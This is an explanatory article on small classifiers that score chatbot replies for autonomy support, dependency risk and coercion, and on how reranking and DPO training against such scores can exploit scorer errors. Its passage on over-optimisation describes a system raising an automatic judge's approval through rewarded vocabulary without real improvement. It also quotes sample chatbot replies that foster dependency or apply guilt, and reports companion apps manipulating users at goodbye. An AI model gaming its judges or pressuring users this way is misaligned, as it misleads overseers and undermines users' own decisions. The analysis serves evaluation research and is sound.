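# Small learned classifiers as judges of dialogue safety, and what happens when systems are optimised against them

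## What a dialogue-safety scorer is and how its scores are used

A dialogue-safety scorer is a small neural network that takes a conversation with a chatbot and one actual or possible reply from the chatbot, and returns a number or label for one property of that reply. The property can be simple, such as whether the reply contains an insult, or subtle, such as whether it leaves a decision to the user. Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece and have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A scorer may have a hundredth as many, so it needs little enough computing power that a developer can run it on every reply a system sends and on many that it never sends.

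Dialogue-safety scorers grew out of the moderation of internet forums, where researchers trained networks to spot toxic comments one at a time. In conversation, whether a response is safe can also depend on the message it answers. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, collected about 11,000 pairs of a message and a response in which every unsafe response looks harmless on its own. One example is "I think so" in reply to a racist generalisation. Their scorer reached 84.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, when it read the message and the response together, and 70.6 when it read only the response.

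Researchers have since turned to subtler properties. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, trained four scorers, for autonomy support, dependency risk, coercion risk and supportiveness, and used their combined score to choose a chatbot's replies. Other automatic judges listed in *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) include conventional text metrics, such as a search for stock refusals, and LLM judges, which are large general-purpose models prompted with grading instructions. Small scorers take little compute to run, so it is tempting to use them to measure a chatbot, pick its replies and train it. Experiments are needed to show how well a score still measures the original property after it has been used in all these ways.

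### How a scorer is made

Developers usually build a scorer by adapting a pretrained model, which has already learned a good deal about language from raw text. Pretrained models come in two main designs. An encoder learns to predict words hidden from a passage, using the words on both sides. A decoder learns to predict each word from the words before it, which enables it to write. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, argue that encoders suit safety judging because it involves reading a finished text and no writing.

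*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides decent evidence for the general point. It compared encoders and decoders of 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe, that differed only in their prediction task and direction of reading. The encoders did better at classification. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after the decoder had extensive further training in gap-filling. These tests measured general language understanding, so they make Jeon and colleagues' argument plausible but don't prove it for safety.

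Encoders used as scorers mostly have 80 to 400 million parameters. Manir and Oates chose DistilRoBERTa, which is at the bottom of that range. Weller and colleagues measured its score on a standard suite of language tests as 83.8, while their own smaller encoder, with 68 million parameters, scored 87.2. Guard models, the larger classifiers that companies use to screen for dangerous content, are mostly decoders. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters, too many to run quickly without a graphics processor.

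Adaptation begins with a new output layer. An encoder turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, and the list for a special token at the front comes to represent the whole input. In *CREST* (2025), which builds on an encoder called XLM-RoBERTa, two small layers turn that list into one number per label, and a final step converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. For a rating from 1 to 5, the output layer can return a single number instead. A small decoder can also be adapted. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) removes the part of an 800-million-parameter language model that picks the next word and replaces it with a single layer that gives a verdict at every token of the reply.

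Training then runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. For a safe-or-unsafe label, the usual error is cross-entropy. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) gives the full formula. For a single example, the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the scorer gave the correct label. The error is 0.01 at 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%, so a confident mistake produces a much larger error than a hesitant one. The error for *HaloGuard 2.0* started at exactly ln 2, or about 0.69, because its new layer started as all zeros and so gave each label a 50% probability for every reply. For numerical ratings, developers commonly use the squared distance between the scorer's number and the label.

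A scorer learns from labelled examples, so it can only learn the judgement that produced the labels. Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers. For the categories that needed human judgement throughout, three people labelled each pair and the majority decided. Labels from larger models cost less. The distillation recipe trains its small classifiers on the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. Jeon and colleagues took a majority vote of seven automatic judges on about 563,000 replies, but the judges hardly agreed. Their kappa was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the researchers dropped the contested replies, kappa rose to about 0.81 and 307,000 replies remained. The remaining labels are cleaner, but a scorer trained only on them learns nothing from the hard cases that were dropped.

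Labels that come with the text take the least work to produce. Manir and Oates generated 2,000 dialogues from templates in six categories, including "manipulative care" and "autonomy building", and each dialogue carried its safety labels from the start. No annotator has to read the dialogues, and the labels are perfectly consistent. But if the template for manipulative care favours certain phrases, a network can reach a low error by learning those phrases, and the training data can't show whether it has learned to recognise manipulation itself.

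### Autonomy support, dependency risk and coercion risk

Suppose a user has told a chatbot about a job offer in another city and now writes: "My sister wants to talk it over at dinner, but I'd rather you just told me. Should I take it?"

The chatbot might answer: "You've said the pay matters, and so does living near your friends. Which would you miss more a year from now? Your sister could be a good person to think it through with." This answer is high in autonomy support, the degree to which a reply leaves decisions, values and coping to the user.

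Or the chatbot might answer: "Skip the dinner. I know you better than she does by now. Take the job, and bring me the next big decision too." Dependency risk is how far a reply encourages the user to rely on the chatbot in place of their own judgement or other people. This reply has a high dependency risk, although the tone is friendly and nobody is under pressure.

Coercion risk is how far a reply steers the user by pressure, fear or guilt. For example, a coercive chatbot might write, "If you turn this down you'll regret it for the rest of your life, and you'll have wasted all the time I spent on you. Say yes tonight."

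There is no obvious reason why a filter for toxic language would block any of these. The properties overlap, since guilt and invented deadlines also take the decision away from the user, but one appears without another often enough to justify separate scores. For example, the advice to skip dinner encourages reliance in a warm tone, while the threat of lifelong regret is harsh without encouraging lasting reliance.

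Researchers define the properties in related but different ways. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment. It divides support for agency into six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, declining to make important decisions for the user, and keeping social boundaries. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) rates how strongly a reply reinforces dependency, from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces dependency). When the user is visibly upset, ordinary empathy gets a neutral 1, which reserves the high scores for replies that feed dependency. The most concrete material on coercion comes from companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to popular apps,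 and 37% drew a manipulative answer, such as a guilt appeal ("You're leaving already?") or a hint of something the user would miss. In their experiments, such answers increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

All this is harder to label than an insult, partly because it depends on context. "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" is innocent at most points in a conversation, but it is an attempt to keep the user talking when they have just said goodbye. Reasonable people also draw the boundary in different places. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, has coding instructions that exclude long conversations, gratitude and affectionate names from dependency as long as the user still functions independently. The instructions put requests for reassurance or permission in a separate category, the delegation of judgements. Singh and colleagues, by contrast,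 count a chatbot's part in repeated reassurance as reinforcement of dependency. A scorer that correctly learned the labels from one scheme would therefore look mistaken under the other.

Human annotators often disagree on these judgements. In Sun and colleagues' data, kappa between annotators was 0.50 for responses that offend the user and 0.24 for responses that overlook a danger to the user's mental or physical health. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers grade replies for agency support. The average agreement between one worker and the mean of the others was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The researchers reasonably decline to treat such ratings as ground truth.

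A scorer that rates one reply at a time can miss problems that develop over a conversation or across many conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, point out that some behaviours become worrying only through repetition, while others appear only after several turns. For example, a single offer to help with a decision is useful, but the fortieth may be a concern if the user has stopped asking friends. Singh and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which the user asks for slightly more closeness each time, the chatbot accepts, and the accepted level becomes the new starting point. Each of those replies could be rated acceptable on its own.

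Practical limits make it hard to let the scorer read the whole conversation, which is the obvious remedy. The encoder in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of guard classifiers, takes at most 512 tokens, while full conversations in the safety benchmark that Kim used average more than 3,000. Newer encoders such as Weller and colleagues' accept about 8,000, but training still takes a lot of computation. To judge a ten-turn conversation at every stage, a scorer must train on the first turn, then the first two, and so on, which comes to 55 turns of text instead of ten. Kim reduces the computation by keeping only the user's messages. That may work for detecting attackers, but it doesn't help with dependency or coercion, where the scorer has to judge the chatbot's replies. Jeon and colleagues gave their two scorers only the last question and answer, and the smaller one did worst on attacks that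 spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions.

### How to tell whether a scorer is any good

Researchers check a scorer by comparing its output with a reference standard, an independent judgement of the same replies by people or by a separate model. For safe-or-unsafe labels, they usually report precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the scorer flags. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and it is high only if both are high.

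A developer can trade precision against recall without retraining the scorer by changing the threshold, the probability at which a reply counts as harmful. The encoder in *Beyond Red-Teaming* had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.93 at a threshold of 0.48. At 0.13, recall rose to 1.00 and precision fell to 0.63. For 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, this means the scorer caught 86 of the harmful ones with 6 false alarms at the higher threshold, and all 100 with 59 false alarms at the lower one.

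Those figures make the scorer look better than it would be in use, because far fewer than half of real conversations are harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by OpenAI that 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a scorer for such messages caught 86% of them and raised a false alarm on 6% of the rest, as the encoder did at its higher threshold, only about one alarm in 230 would be correct. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use, and such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the harm was in the test.

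For ratings on a scale, researchers more often report correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two sets of scores rise and fall together. But judges whose scores correlate highly can still support different conclusions. Singh and colleagues had two LLM judges rate the same 800 conversations. The rank correlation between their overall scores was 0.80, yet the two sets of scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. This happened partly because the conversations came from eight very different chatbots. Both judges could tell a clingy chatbot from a reserved one, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among conversations with the same chatbot, the average correlation was 0.47. The judges also used the low end of the scale differently, which a rank correlation does not measure.

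A scorer is well calibrated if about 90% of the replies it rates as 90% likely to be safe are safe, and likewise for other probabilities. A scorer can rank replies well and still be badly calibrated. Calibration matters when a system sends only doubtful cases to a human or a larger model, because a harmful reply that the scorer rates as safe with high confidence (a confident miss) never reaches the second check.

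Raw agreement is the easiest figure to report and among the easiest to misread. Suppose two raters each look at 100 replies and each flag 5, and they agree on 2 of those. Then 2 replies have two flags, 6 have one and 92 have none, so the raters agree on 94 replies out of 100. But most of that agreement comes free. Two people who each flagged 5 replies at random would both flag a given reply with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, which adds up to 90.5%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

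κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

The two raters agreed on 94% of replies, but each confirmed only two of the other's five flags. Lower raw agreement can also include more agreement beyond chance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that their LLM judge agreed with the majority of expert raters in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This implies a chance agreement of only 50%, so far more of the agreement was beyond chance than in the 94% example. Since most replies in ordinary use are harmless, raw agreement alone is close to worthless for dialogue safety.

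### From measuring to training

How much a scorer's errors matter depends on what a developer does with the scores. The least risky use is measurement, where the developer runs the scorer over a sample of replies and reports the average. This doesn't change the chatbot, so an error in the scorer misleads only the reader of the report. Sturgeon and colleagues want their benchmark used only for measurement and write that its scores "should not be optimization targets for model developers".

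In filtering, the system blocks or replaces any reply that scores too badly. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that checks each token as the chatbot produces it, so that the system can stop a reply partway through. A filter lets through any harmful reply that the scorer fails to recognise, but it does not search for such replies.

In reranking, or best-of-n, the system generates several candidate replies and returns the one with the highest score. Manir and Oates used five candidates. The chatbot's parameters do not change, but the scores determine which reply the user sees on every turn. With more candidates, an unusual reply with an undeserved high score is more likely to appear.

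Developers can also use the scores to create training data. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they assemble pairs of replies to the same message, one better and one worse, and adjust the model without reinforcement learning so that the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one. When a scorer decides which reply counts as better, as in one of the systems that Manir and Oates tested, its ratings shape the model's parameters and so affect every later conversation, even if the scorer is no longer running.

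Reinforcement learning optimises most strongly against the scorer. The model writes replies, the scorer grades them, training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and the cycle repeats many times. With each round, the model's replies can move further from the kind of text the scorer was trained on.

Researchers often measure how far optimisation has moved a model by KL divergence, in units called nats. For each reply the optimised model writes, they calculate how many times more probable it is under that model than under the original, then average the natural logarithms of these ratios. Zero means that nothing has changed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a bound showing that picking the best of five ordinary samples moves a system by at most about 0.8 nats. Training has no such built-in limit, so developers often add a penalty for KL divergence. Distance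 is only a rough guide to danger. Wahi points out that a small shift can do damage if the scorer's mistake lies close to what the model already tends to write, and that a large shift can be harmless if the scorer stays accurate throughout.

The main worry about all of these uses except plain measurement is that optimisation selects for a scorer's errors along with its correct judgements. The score is only a proxy for the property that people care about. Suppose a scorer has learned to reward the phrase "it's your decision". Among ordinary replies this may hardly matter, because the phrase usually accompanies respect for the user's choice. But a system that keeps the highest-scoring replies will keep the ones with the phrase, including those that go on to tell the user exactly what to do, and a model trained on them will learn to say it everywhere. This can happen without the model understanding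 the scorer or intending anything. Errors do damage when they rank a worse reply above a better one, so an error that shifts every score by the same amount is harmless. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where the real property stops improving or gets worse. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that satisfied an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, had not changed.

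## Four scorers for autonomy, dependency, coercion and supportiveness

Manir and Oates's system, published in April 2026, uses four scorers to pick the best of five replies from a small chatbot and to supply the preferences for training another version of the chatbot with DPO. The chatbot holds supportive conversations with users who are stressed or unsure of themselves. Ordinary training rewards replies that are helpful and contain nothing harmful, but a reply can do well on both counts and still teach a user to ask permission for everything. Manir and Oates therefore defined a separate target, which they call autonomy-preserving utility. It rises with the scores for autonomy support and supportiveness and falls with the scores for dependency risk and coercion risk.

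Reranking raised the chatbot's average utility from 0.162 to 0.412, and DPO raised it to 0.342. Both figures come from the same scorers that the two methods were optimising for, and human raters checked only 24 examples. The setup is simple enough that a reader can test several of the claims with arithmetic.

### Dialogues from templates

The 2,000 synthetic dialogues fall into six categories. Besides manipulative care and autonomy building, they include reassurance dependence (a user keeps returning to hear that all is well), overprotection (the chatbot treats a capable adult as fragile) and boundary inconsistency (the chatbot respects a limit at one point and ignores it at another). Manir and Oates used 1,400 dialogues for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing.

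Each prompt also contains a structured description of the user. In the paper's example, the user is a student who wants to finish coursework without burning out, refuses to work through the night, prefers encouragement to pressure and has exams coming up. The description also includes a "vulnerability" of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a promise to study two hours a day. The student then writes that they are falling behind and may have to stay up all night to catch up.

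A description like this makes autonomy easier to judge because it records the user's own limits. Encouraging the all-nighter would go against a boundary the student set, while forbidding it would take the decision away from the student. In the paper's notation, however, each scorer's only inputs are the conversation and the candidate reply. If the code follows the notation, the rule against all-nighters would be available to a scorer only if it came up in the conversation.

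A more serious worry is that the test dialogues may be too similar to the training dialogues. Two dialogues from one template can differ in little more than the words that fill the slots. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a scorer can do well on the second by memorising the first. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Narrow Decision Models*, where they trained a small encoder to route legal documents. They used separate templates for training and testing, checked whether the network could find the answer by a shortcut, and tested it on organisation charts it had never seen. Manir and Oates do not report separating templates or checking for shortcuts. Good results on their 400 test dialogues could therefore come from scorers that recognise little more than the templates.

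Evidence is also sparser in real conversations. For *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label 114 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. The annotators labelled users, whereas Manir and Oates's scorers rate chatbots. Still, a dialogue written to display reassurance dependence shows in a few turns a pattern that may take weeks to emerge in a real chat history.

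The scorers are four copies of DistilRoBERTa, one for each property, each trained to predict a rating from 1 to 5 using labels that follow a written rubric. DistilRoBERTa has six layers and 82 million parameters, against 125 million for RoBERTa-base, the model it imitates, and runs about twice as fast, according to *DistilRoBERTa base model*, the documentation page from Hugging Face, which released it. Together the four scorers have 328 million parameters, roughly a fifth as many as the chatbot they grade. Because the networks are separate, one can see which property moved when the total changes. The four ratings still aren't independent evidence, because a stock phrase that misleads one scorer also appeared in the training dialogues of the other three.

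### Five replies and a care signal

The chatbot is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Manir and Oates fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This fine-tuned chatbot is the baseline for everything that follows.

The "care-conditioned neuromodulation" in the paper's title means that a small network, the care controller, estimates how vulnerable the user is and adjusts how readily the chatbot picks less likely words. The controller returns a care signal *m* between 0 and 1. In the experiments, it worked from the structured description of the user. On held-out data, its estimates correlated with the labelled vulnerability at 0.668, so they account for a little under half of the variation.

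It is hard to say whether 0.668 is a good result, because the description in the paper's example contains the line "Vulnerability: 0.72", the number the controller has to predict. If such lines stayed in its input, the controller only had to copy a number and did it badly. The result would be fair if Manir and Oates removed them, because the controller then had to infer vulnerability from the user's goals, limits and sources of stress. A fuller version of the controller also takes in the dialogue and a memory with 16 slots for facts about the user, but Manir and Oates did not train these parts jointly with the chatbot.

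The care signal acts on two settings. Temperature controls how strongly the chatbot favours its most probable next words. The software raises each word's probability to the power of one over the temperature and then rescales the results to add up to one, so a low temperature makes a likely word likelier still. Top-p, as *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains, restricts the choice to the smallest set of words whose probabilities together reach a threshold. Manir and Oates set them as follows:

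temperature = 0.90 − 0.40*m*

top-p = 0.95 − 0.12*m*

They also specify upper and lower limits, but no value of *m* between 0 and 1 reaches them.

Suppose that after the word "You", the chatbot gives "could" a probability of 60%, "should" 30% and "must" 10%. With a care signal of 0, "must" still comes up about 9% of the time. With a care signal of 1, "could" rises to 80%, "should" falls to 20%, and top-p removes "must" altogether, which is what one would want for a vulnerable user. But if "must" had been the most probable word, at 60%, the same settings would have raised it to 80%. A lower temperature favours the words that are already most probable, whether or not they respect the user's autonomy, so any benefit depends on the fine-tuned chatbot's most probable replies also being its most respectful ones.

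The system writes five candidate replies to each prompt, and only one of them uses the care signal:

| Candidate | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Sample 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Sample 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Sample 3 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Care-conditioned | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.95 |

For a care signal of 0.72, the care-conditioned reply would have a temperature of about 0.61 and a top-p of about 0.86, which lie between the settings for samples 1 and 2. No care signal can move these settings outside the range covered by the other four candidates. In the pipeline that Manir and Oates describe, the signal affects the text only through these settings, so the care-conditioned reply is close to being one more ordinary sample. This matters for the ablation, the test in which they removed it.

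### The utility function

The four scorers rate all five candidates, which takes 20 ratings per turn, and the system returns the candidate with the highest utility:

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness − 0.03 × length penalty

The length penalty is proportional to the number of characters in the reply and discourages long answers. Without it, utility ranges from −9.9 to 4.5. A reply with the middle rating of 3 on every scale gets −2.7, so an average utility near zero means the ratings are, overall, more favourable than the middle.

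Manir and Oates acknowledge that they chose the weights by hand. The weights strongly favour reducing coercion and dependency over increasing supportiveness. A one-point drop in coercion offsets a 3.6-point drop in supportiveness, and a one-point drop in dependency offsets a drop of almost three points. This may be reasonable for a system meant to avoid clingy chatbots, but it also makes errors in some scorers matter more than errors in others. A one-point error in the coercion score shifts the total by 1.25, while the same error in the supportiveness score shifts it by 0.35 and will seldom change which reply wins.

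A weighted sum also lets good ratings offset bad ones. For example, a warm, detailed reply might score 5 for both autonomy and supportiveness and 1 for dependency, but 3 for coercion because one line pressures the user. Its utility is 2.0. A plain reply that scores 3 for both autonomy and supportiveness and 1 for both dependency and coercion has a utility of 1.8, so the system would send the reply that pressures the user.

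Manir and Oates seem to have foreseen this. Their formal decision rule picks the reply with the highest utility among those whose estimated risk is below a threshold, which depends on the care signal. This rule could reject the coercive reply before comparing utilities. But the pipeline's steps include neither the risk estimator nor the threshold. The system scores the candidates and picks the one with the highest utility, so the version they tested apparently lacked this safeguard.

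The appendix also contains a worked scoring example, but its utilities don't follow from the formula. The last column below applies the formula to the ratings, without the length penalty.

| Candidate | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness | Printed utility | Utility by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Sample 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.90 |
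| Sample 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Care-conditioned | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 2.80 |

The length penalty can't explain the difference, because it only lowers utility and the printed figure for the greedy reply is 0.40 too high. A change of scale can't explain it either. Going from sample 2 to sample 1 adds 1.10 by the formula and 0.10 in print, while going from sample 1 to the care-conditioned reply adds 0.90 by the formula and 0.20 in print. Both columns rank the candidates in the same order, so the same reply wins. Perhaps Manir and Oates made up the numbers as an illustration. The inconsistency is a small flaw, but a reader who wants to rebuild the system has only the formula and this example to work from.

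### Where the gain comes from

The paper's main comparison and its ablation give average utilities for five set-ups:

| Set-up | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned chatbot (baseline) | 0.162 |
| Care-conditioned reply alone | −0.150 |
| Reranking without the care-conditioned reply | 0.025 |
| DPO | 0.342 |
| Reranking with all five candidates | 0.412 |

The full system's utility is 0.25 higher than the baseline's. By Manir and Oates's own scores, most of this gain comes from lower coercion, although they present the system as balancing four properties. Utility is a weighted sum, so the gain is the sum of the changes in the four ratings, each multiplied by its weight. The average coercion rating fell by 0.16 points, which contributes 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.20. Supportiveness did not change, and autonomy and dependency together contribute the remaining 0.05.

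An average fall of 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 could mean that about one reply in six dropped by a full point, or that nearly all replies became very slightly milder. Users might well notice the first change if those replies had been threatening. The second would be of little interest, because coercion ratings on the synthetic dialogues were already low. Manir and Oates describe an average of 2.08, from their trial on real emotional-support conversations, as notably higher than in the synthetic setting. So the scorer was mostly distinguishing between replies near the harmless end of its scale, and an average can't show whether the worst replies improved.

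Manir and Oates offer the steady supportiveness rating as evidence that the gain is genuine. They suggest that supportiveness would also have risen if the replies had merely become wordier or picked up superficial features that inflate the scores. The test is reasonable but weak, because the formula gives supportiveness a low weight. If the four ratings vary equally and independently among the candidates, choosing the highest utility moves each rating in proportion to its weight, so supportiveness would move only 0.35/1.25, or 28%, as far as coercion. Coercion fell by 0.16, so the expected rise in supportiveness is less than 0.05, and a flat result is unsurprising whether or not the other ratings are sound.

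The bigger problem is that the same scores are used to select replies and to grade them, so an error that helps a reply win also raises its grade. Suppose five replies are equally good, and the scorers' combined error varies randomly between them with a standard deviation of 0.215. The largest of the five errors would average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, so reranking would show a gain of 0.25 when nothing had improved. An error of that size amounts to less than a fifth of a point on the coercion scale. This doesn't prove that the reported gain is noise, since the candidates surely differ in quality and the scorers surely detect some of the difference. But scorers this small could easily make errors that large, so the gain in utility alone isn't enough to distinguish real improvement from scorer error.

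Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures it in a related situation, where developers try several variants of a system and report the best one's score on the same test items they used to choose it. The reported score was 1.5 percentage points too high with three variants and 4.0 points too high with 50. When two systems were equally good but one had more variants to choose from, that one was declared the winner 71% to 88% of the time. The remedy is to choose with one set of scores and report with another. Manir and Oates could do this by grading the chosen replies with scorers that weren't used to choose them, ideally ones trained on different data.

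*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) has the same loop. It tested an AI agent on requests such as how to keep someone "emotionally hooked". An LLM judge rated the agent's outputs, and a filter replaced those rated risky. The same judge then found no harmful compliance on the main benchmark. The filter may work well, but one would expect a count close to zero when the filter has already removed the outputs that this judge rates as risky.

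Reranking also requires the scorers to put five replies to the same message in the right order, and a scorer that can tell a manipulative dialogue from a benign one may not be able to do that. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a large LLM judge that chose among four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all replies, its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would accept, but among replies to the same prompt the correlation was only 0.27. The judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

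Differences between prompts caused most of the variation in those scores, much as differences between chatbots raised the correlation between Singh and colleagues' two judges. Template dialogues in six categories could easily have the same effect, because a scorer can tell them apart by recognising the category, which doesn't help it choose among five replies to one student.

Landesberg's judge performed worse because its scores were coarse. It used only about 20 different values, so two replies to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time. When the judge compared two replies directly, it achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, against 21.1% when it scored them separately. A small scorer that returns fractions avoids exact ties, but the differences between its scores for similar replies may be smaller than its error. Direct comparison would be natural to try with the four properties,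 but it would need training data made up of pairs of replies to the same message instead of single replies with ratings.

### Training on the scores with DPO

Manir and Oates's strongest competitor to reranking is a version of the chatbot that they trained with DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a simpler substitute for training a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, and then optimising the chatbot against it by reinforcement learning. For each pair of replies to a prompt, DPO calculates how much more probable the better reply has become since training began, and does the same for the worse reply. The error for the pair is

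−ln σ(β[ln(*p*(better)/*p*₀(better)) − ln(*p*(worse)/*p*₀(worse))])

where *p* is a reply's probability under the chatbot in training and *p*₀ its probability under the original. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. At the start, *p* equals *p*₀, both logarithms are zero and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Say β is 0.1. If the better reply becomes twice as probable as before and the worse one half as probable, the error falls to about 0.63.

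DPO trains on pairs of replies in which one reply is labelled as better. Rafailov and colleagues treat people as the standard source of these labels, but Manir and Oates used the utility from their four scorers. Training may concentrate on some of the scorers' mistakes, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the chatbot still ranks contrary to their labels. If a scorer has mislabelled a pair, and the other pairs teach the chatbot the opposite lesson, the chatbot keeps ranking that pair contrary to its label and the pair keeps getting extra weight.

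Manir and Oates do not describe how they formed the pairs, although this can change what the chatbot learns. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a usable method. The developers sampled four replies to each prompt, had a large judge model score them, and paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. They discarded any pair in which one reply was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the chatbot might otherwise learn only a preference about length. The same could happen in the care-conditioned system, because its reranking formula explicitly favours short replies.

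The DPO chatbot scored 0.342. Its gain of 0.18 over the baseline is 72% of the gain from reranking. It also takes much less computation to run, because it writes one reply per turn and no longer needs the scorers, whereas reranking needs five replies and 20 ratings. A developer might reasonably prefer the DPO chatbot even if reranking's 0.07 advantage were certain.

The 0.07 difference between the reranker and the DPO chatbot is far from certain. The reranker uses the scorers to pick the highest-scoring answer to every test prompt, whereas the DPO chatbot was trained with them but does not use them at test time, so the winner's curse favours the reranker. Chance could also account for some of the difference. If the gap between the two systems on a single prompt had a standard deviation of one utility point, the average over 400 prompts would have a standard error of 0.05, and 0.07 would not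 be a reliable lead. The real uncertainty would be larger because dialogues from the same template are near-copies. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 0.25 advantage over the baseline, which is five times that standard error.

### Does the care signal help?

The care signal is the most original part of the system, but it has the weakest evidence. A chatbot that always gives the care-conditioned reply scores −0.150, which is 0.31 below the baseline, so it would be better to ignore the signal than to rely on it.

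Manir and Oates attribute this mainly to reduced diversity, arguing that cautious settings produce less varied replies, but their own settings don't fit that explanation. The greedy baseline uses a temperature of 0.2, while the care-conditioned reply never goes below 0.5, so the care-conditioned reply has the less cautious setting. Variety also has no obvious value when there is only one reply to choose from.

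A likelier explanation is that small models write worse at higher temperatures. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports a test of six models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two recent Google models hardly changed. When the other four answered without a separate reasoning step, they did worse as the temperature rose, and the worst affected, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 54% correct to 42%. Supportive conversation is a different task, but there is little reason to expect a model with a tenth as many parameters to be less affected by temperature.

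Manir and Oates argue that the care signal helps when combined with reranking because it adds safer replies to the candidates. Their evidence is an ablation in which reranking scores 0.412 with all five candidates and 0.025 without the care-conditioned one. Taken at face value, this means the care-conditioned reply accounts for more than the whole gain.

But 0.025 is lower than the baseline's 0.162, which should be impossible. For each prompt, the system picks the candidate with the highest utility, and the candidates include the baseline's greedy reply. The average utility of the chosen replies should therefore be at least as high as the baseline's. Manir and Oates do not explain the figure.

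The drop of 0.387 is odder still because the full system selected the care-conditioned reply in 17% of test examples. Removing that reply should change nothing in the other 83%, since the same winner is still available. The entire drop would then have to come from the 17%, an average loss of about 2.3 utility points on each of those prompts. That is nine times the system's average gain over the baseline. The care-conditioned reply would have to be far better than all four alternatives on one prompt in six, which is unlikely for a candidate that scores −0.150 on average and has such ordinary settings.

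The ablation's low score seems more likely to come from some other difference between the ablation and the full system than from the length penalty. If the system chose replies with the penalty and Manir and Oates reported utility without it, a short reply could be selected and then lower the average. But the full system used the same formula and still reached 0.412, so the penalty would have to lower the score this way only when the care-conditioned reply was missing. If the ablation also left out the greedy reply and chose among the three ordinary samples, it could have scored below the baseline. Fresh samples or a different set of prompts could also have shifted the figures. In any of these cases, the comparison of 0.412 with 0.025 measures more than the effect of the care signal.

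The selection rate is easier to interpret, and it is not encouraging. If the five candidates were equally likely to win, each would win 20% of the time, but the care-conditioned reply won 17%. Manir and Oates read this figure as a sign that the signal introduces replies that ordinary decoding would not usually produce, but an ordinary extra sample would win about as often. To test this, they could replace the care-conditioned reply with a fifth ordinary sample at a fixed temperature of, say, 0.7, and keep everything else the same. If the average stayed near 0.41, the gain would come from the extra attempt and the scorers that judged it, not from the estimate of the user's vulnerability.

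## How far the four scorers were checked against people

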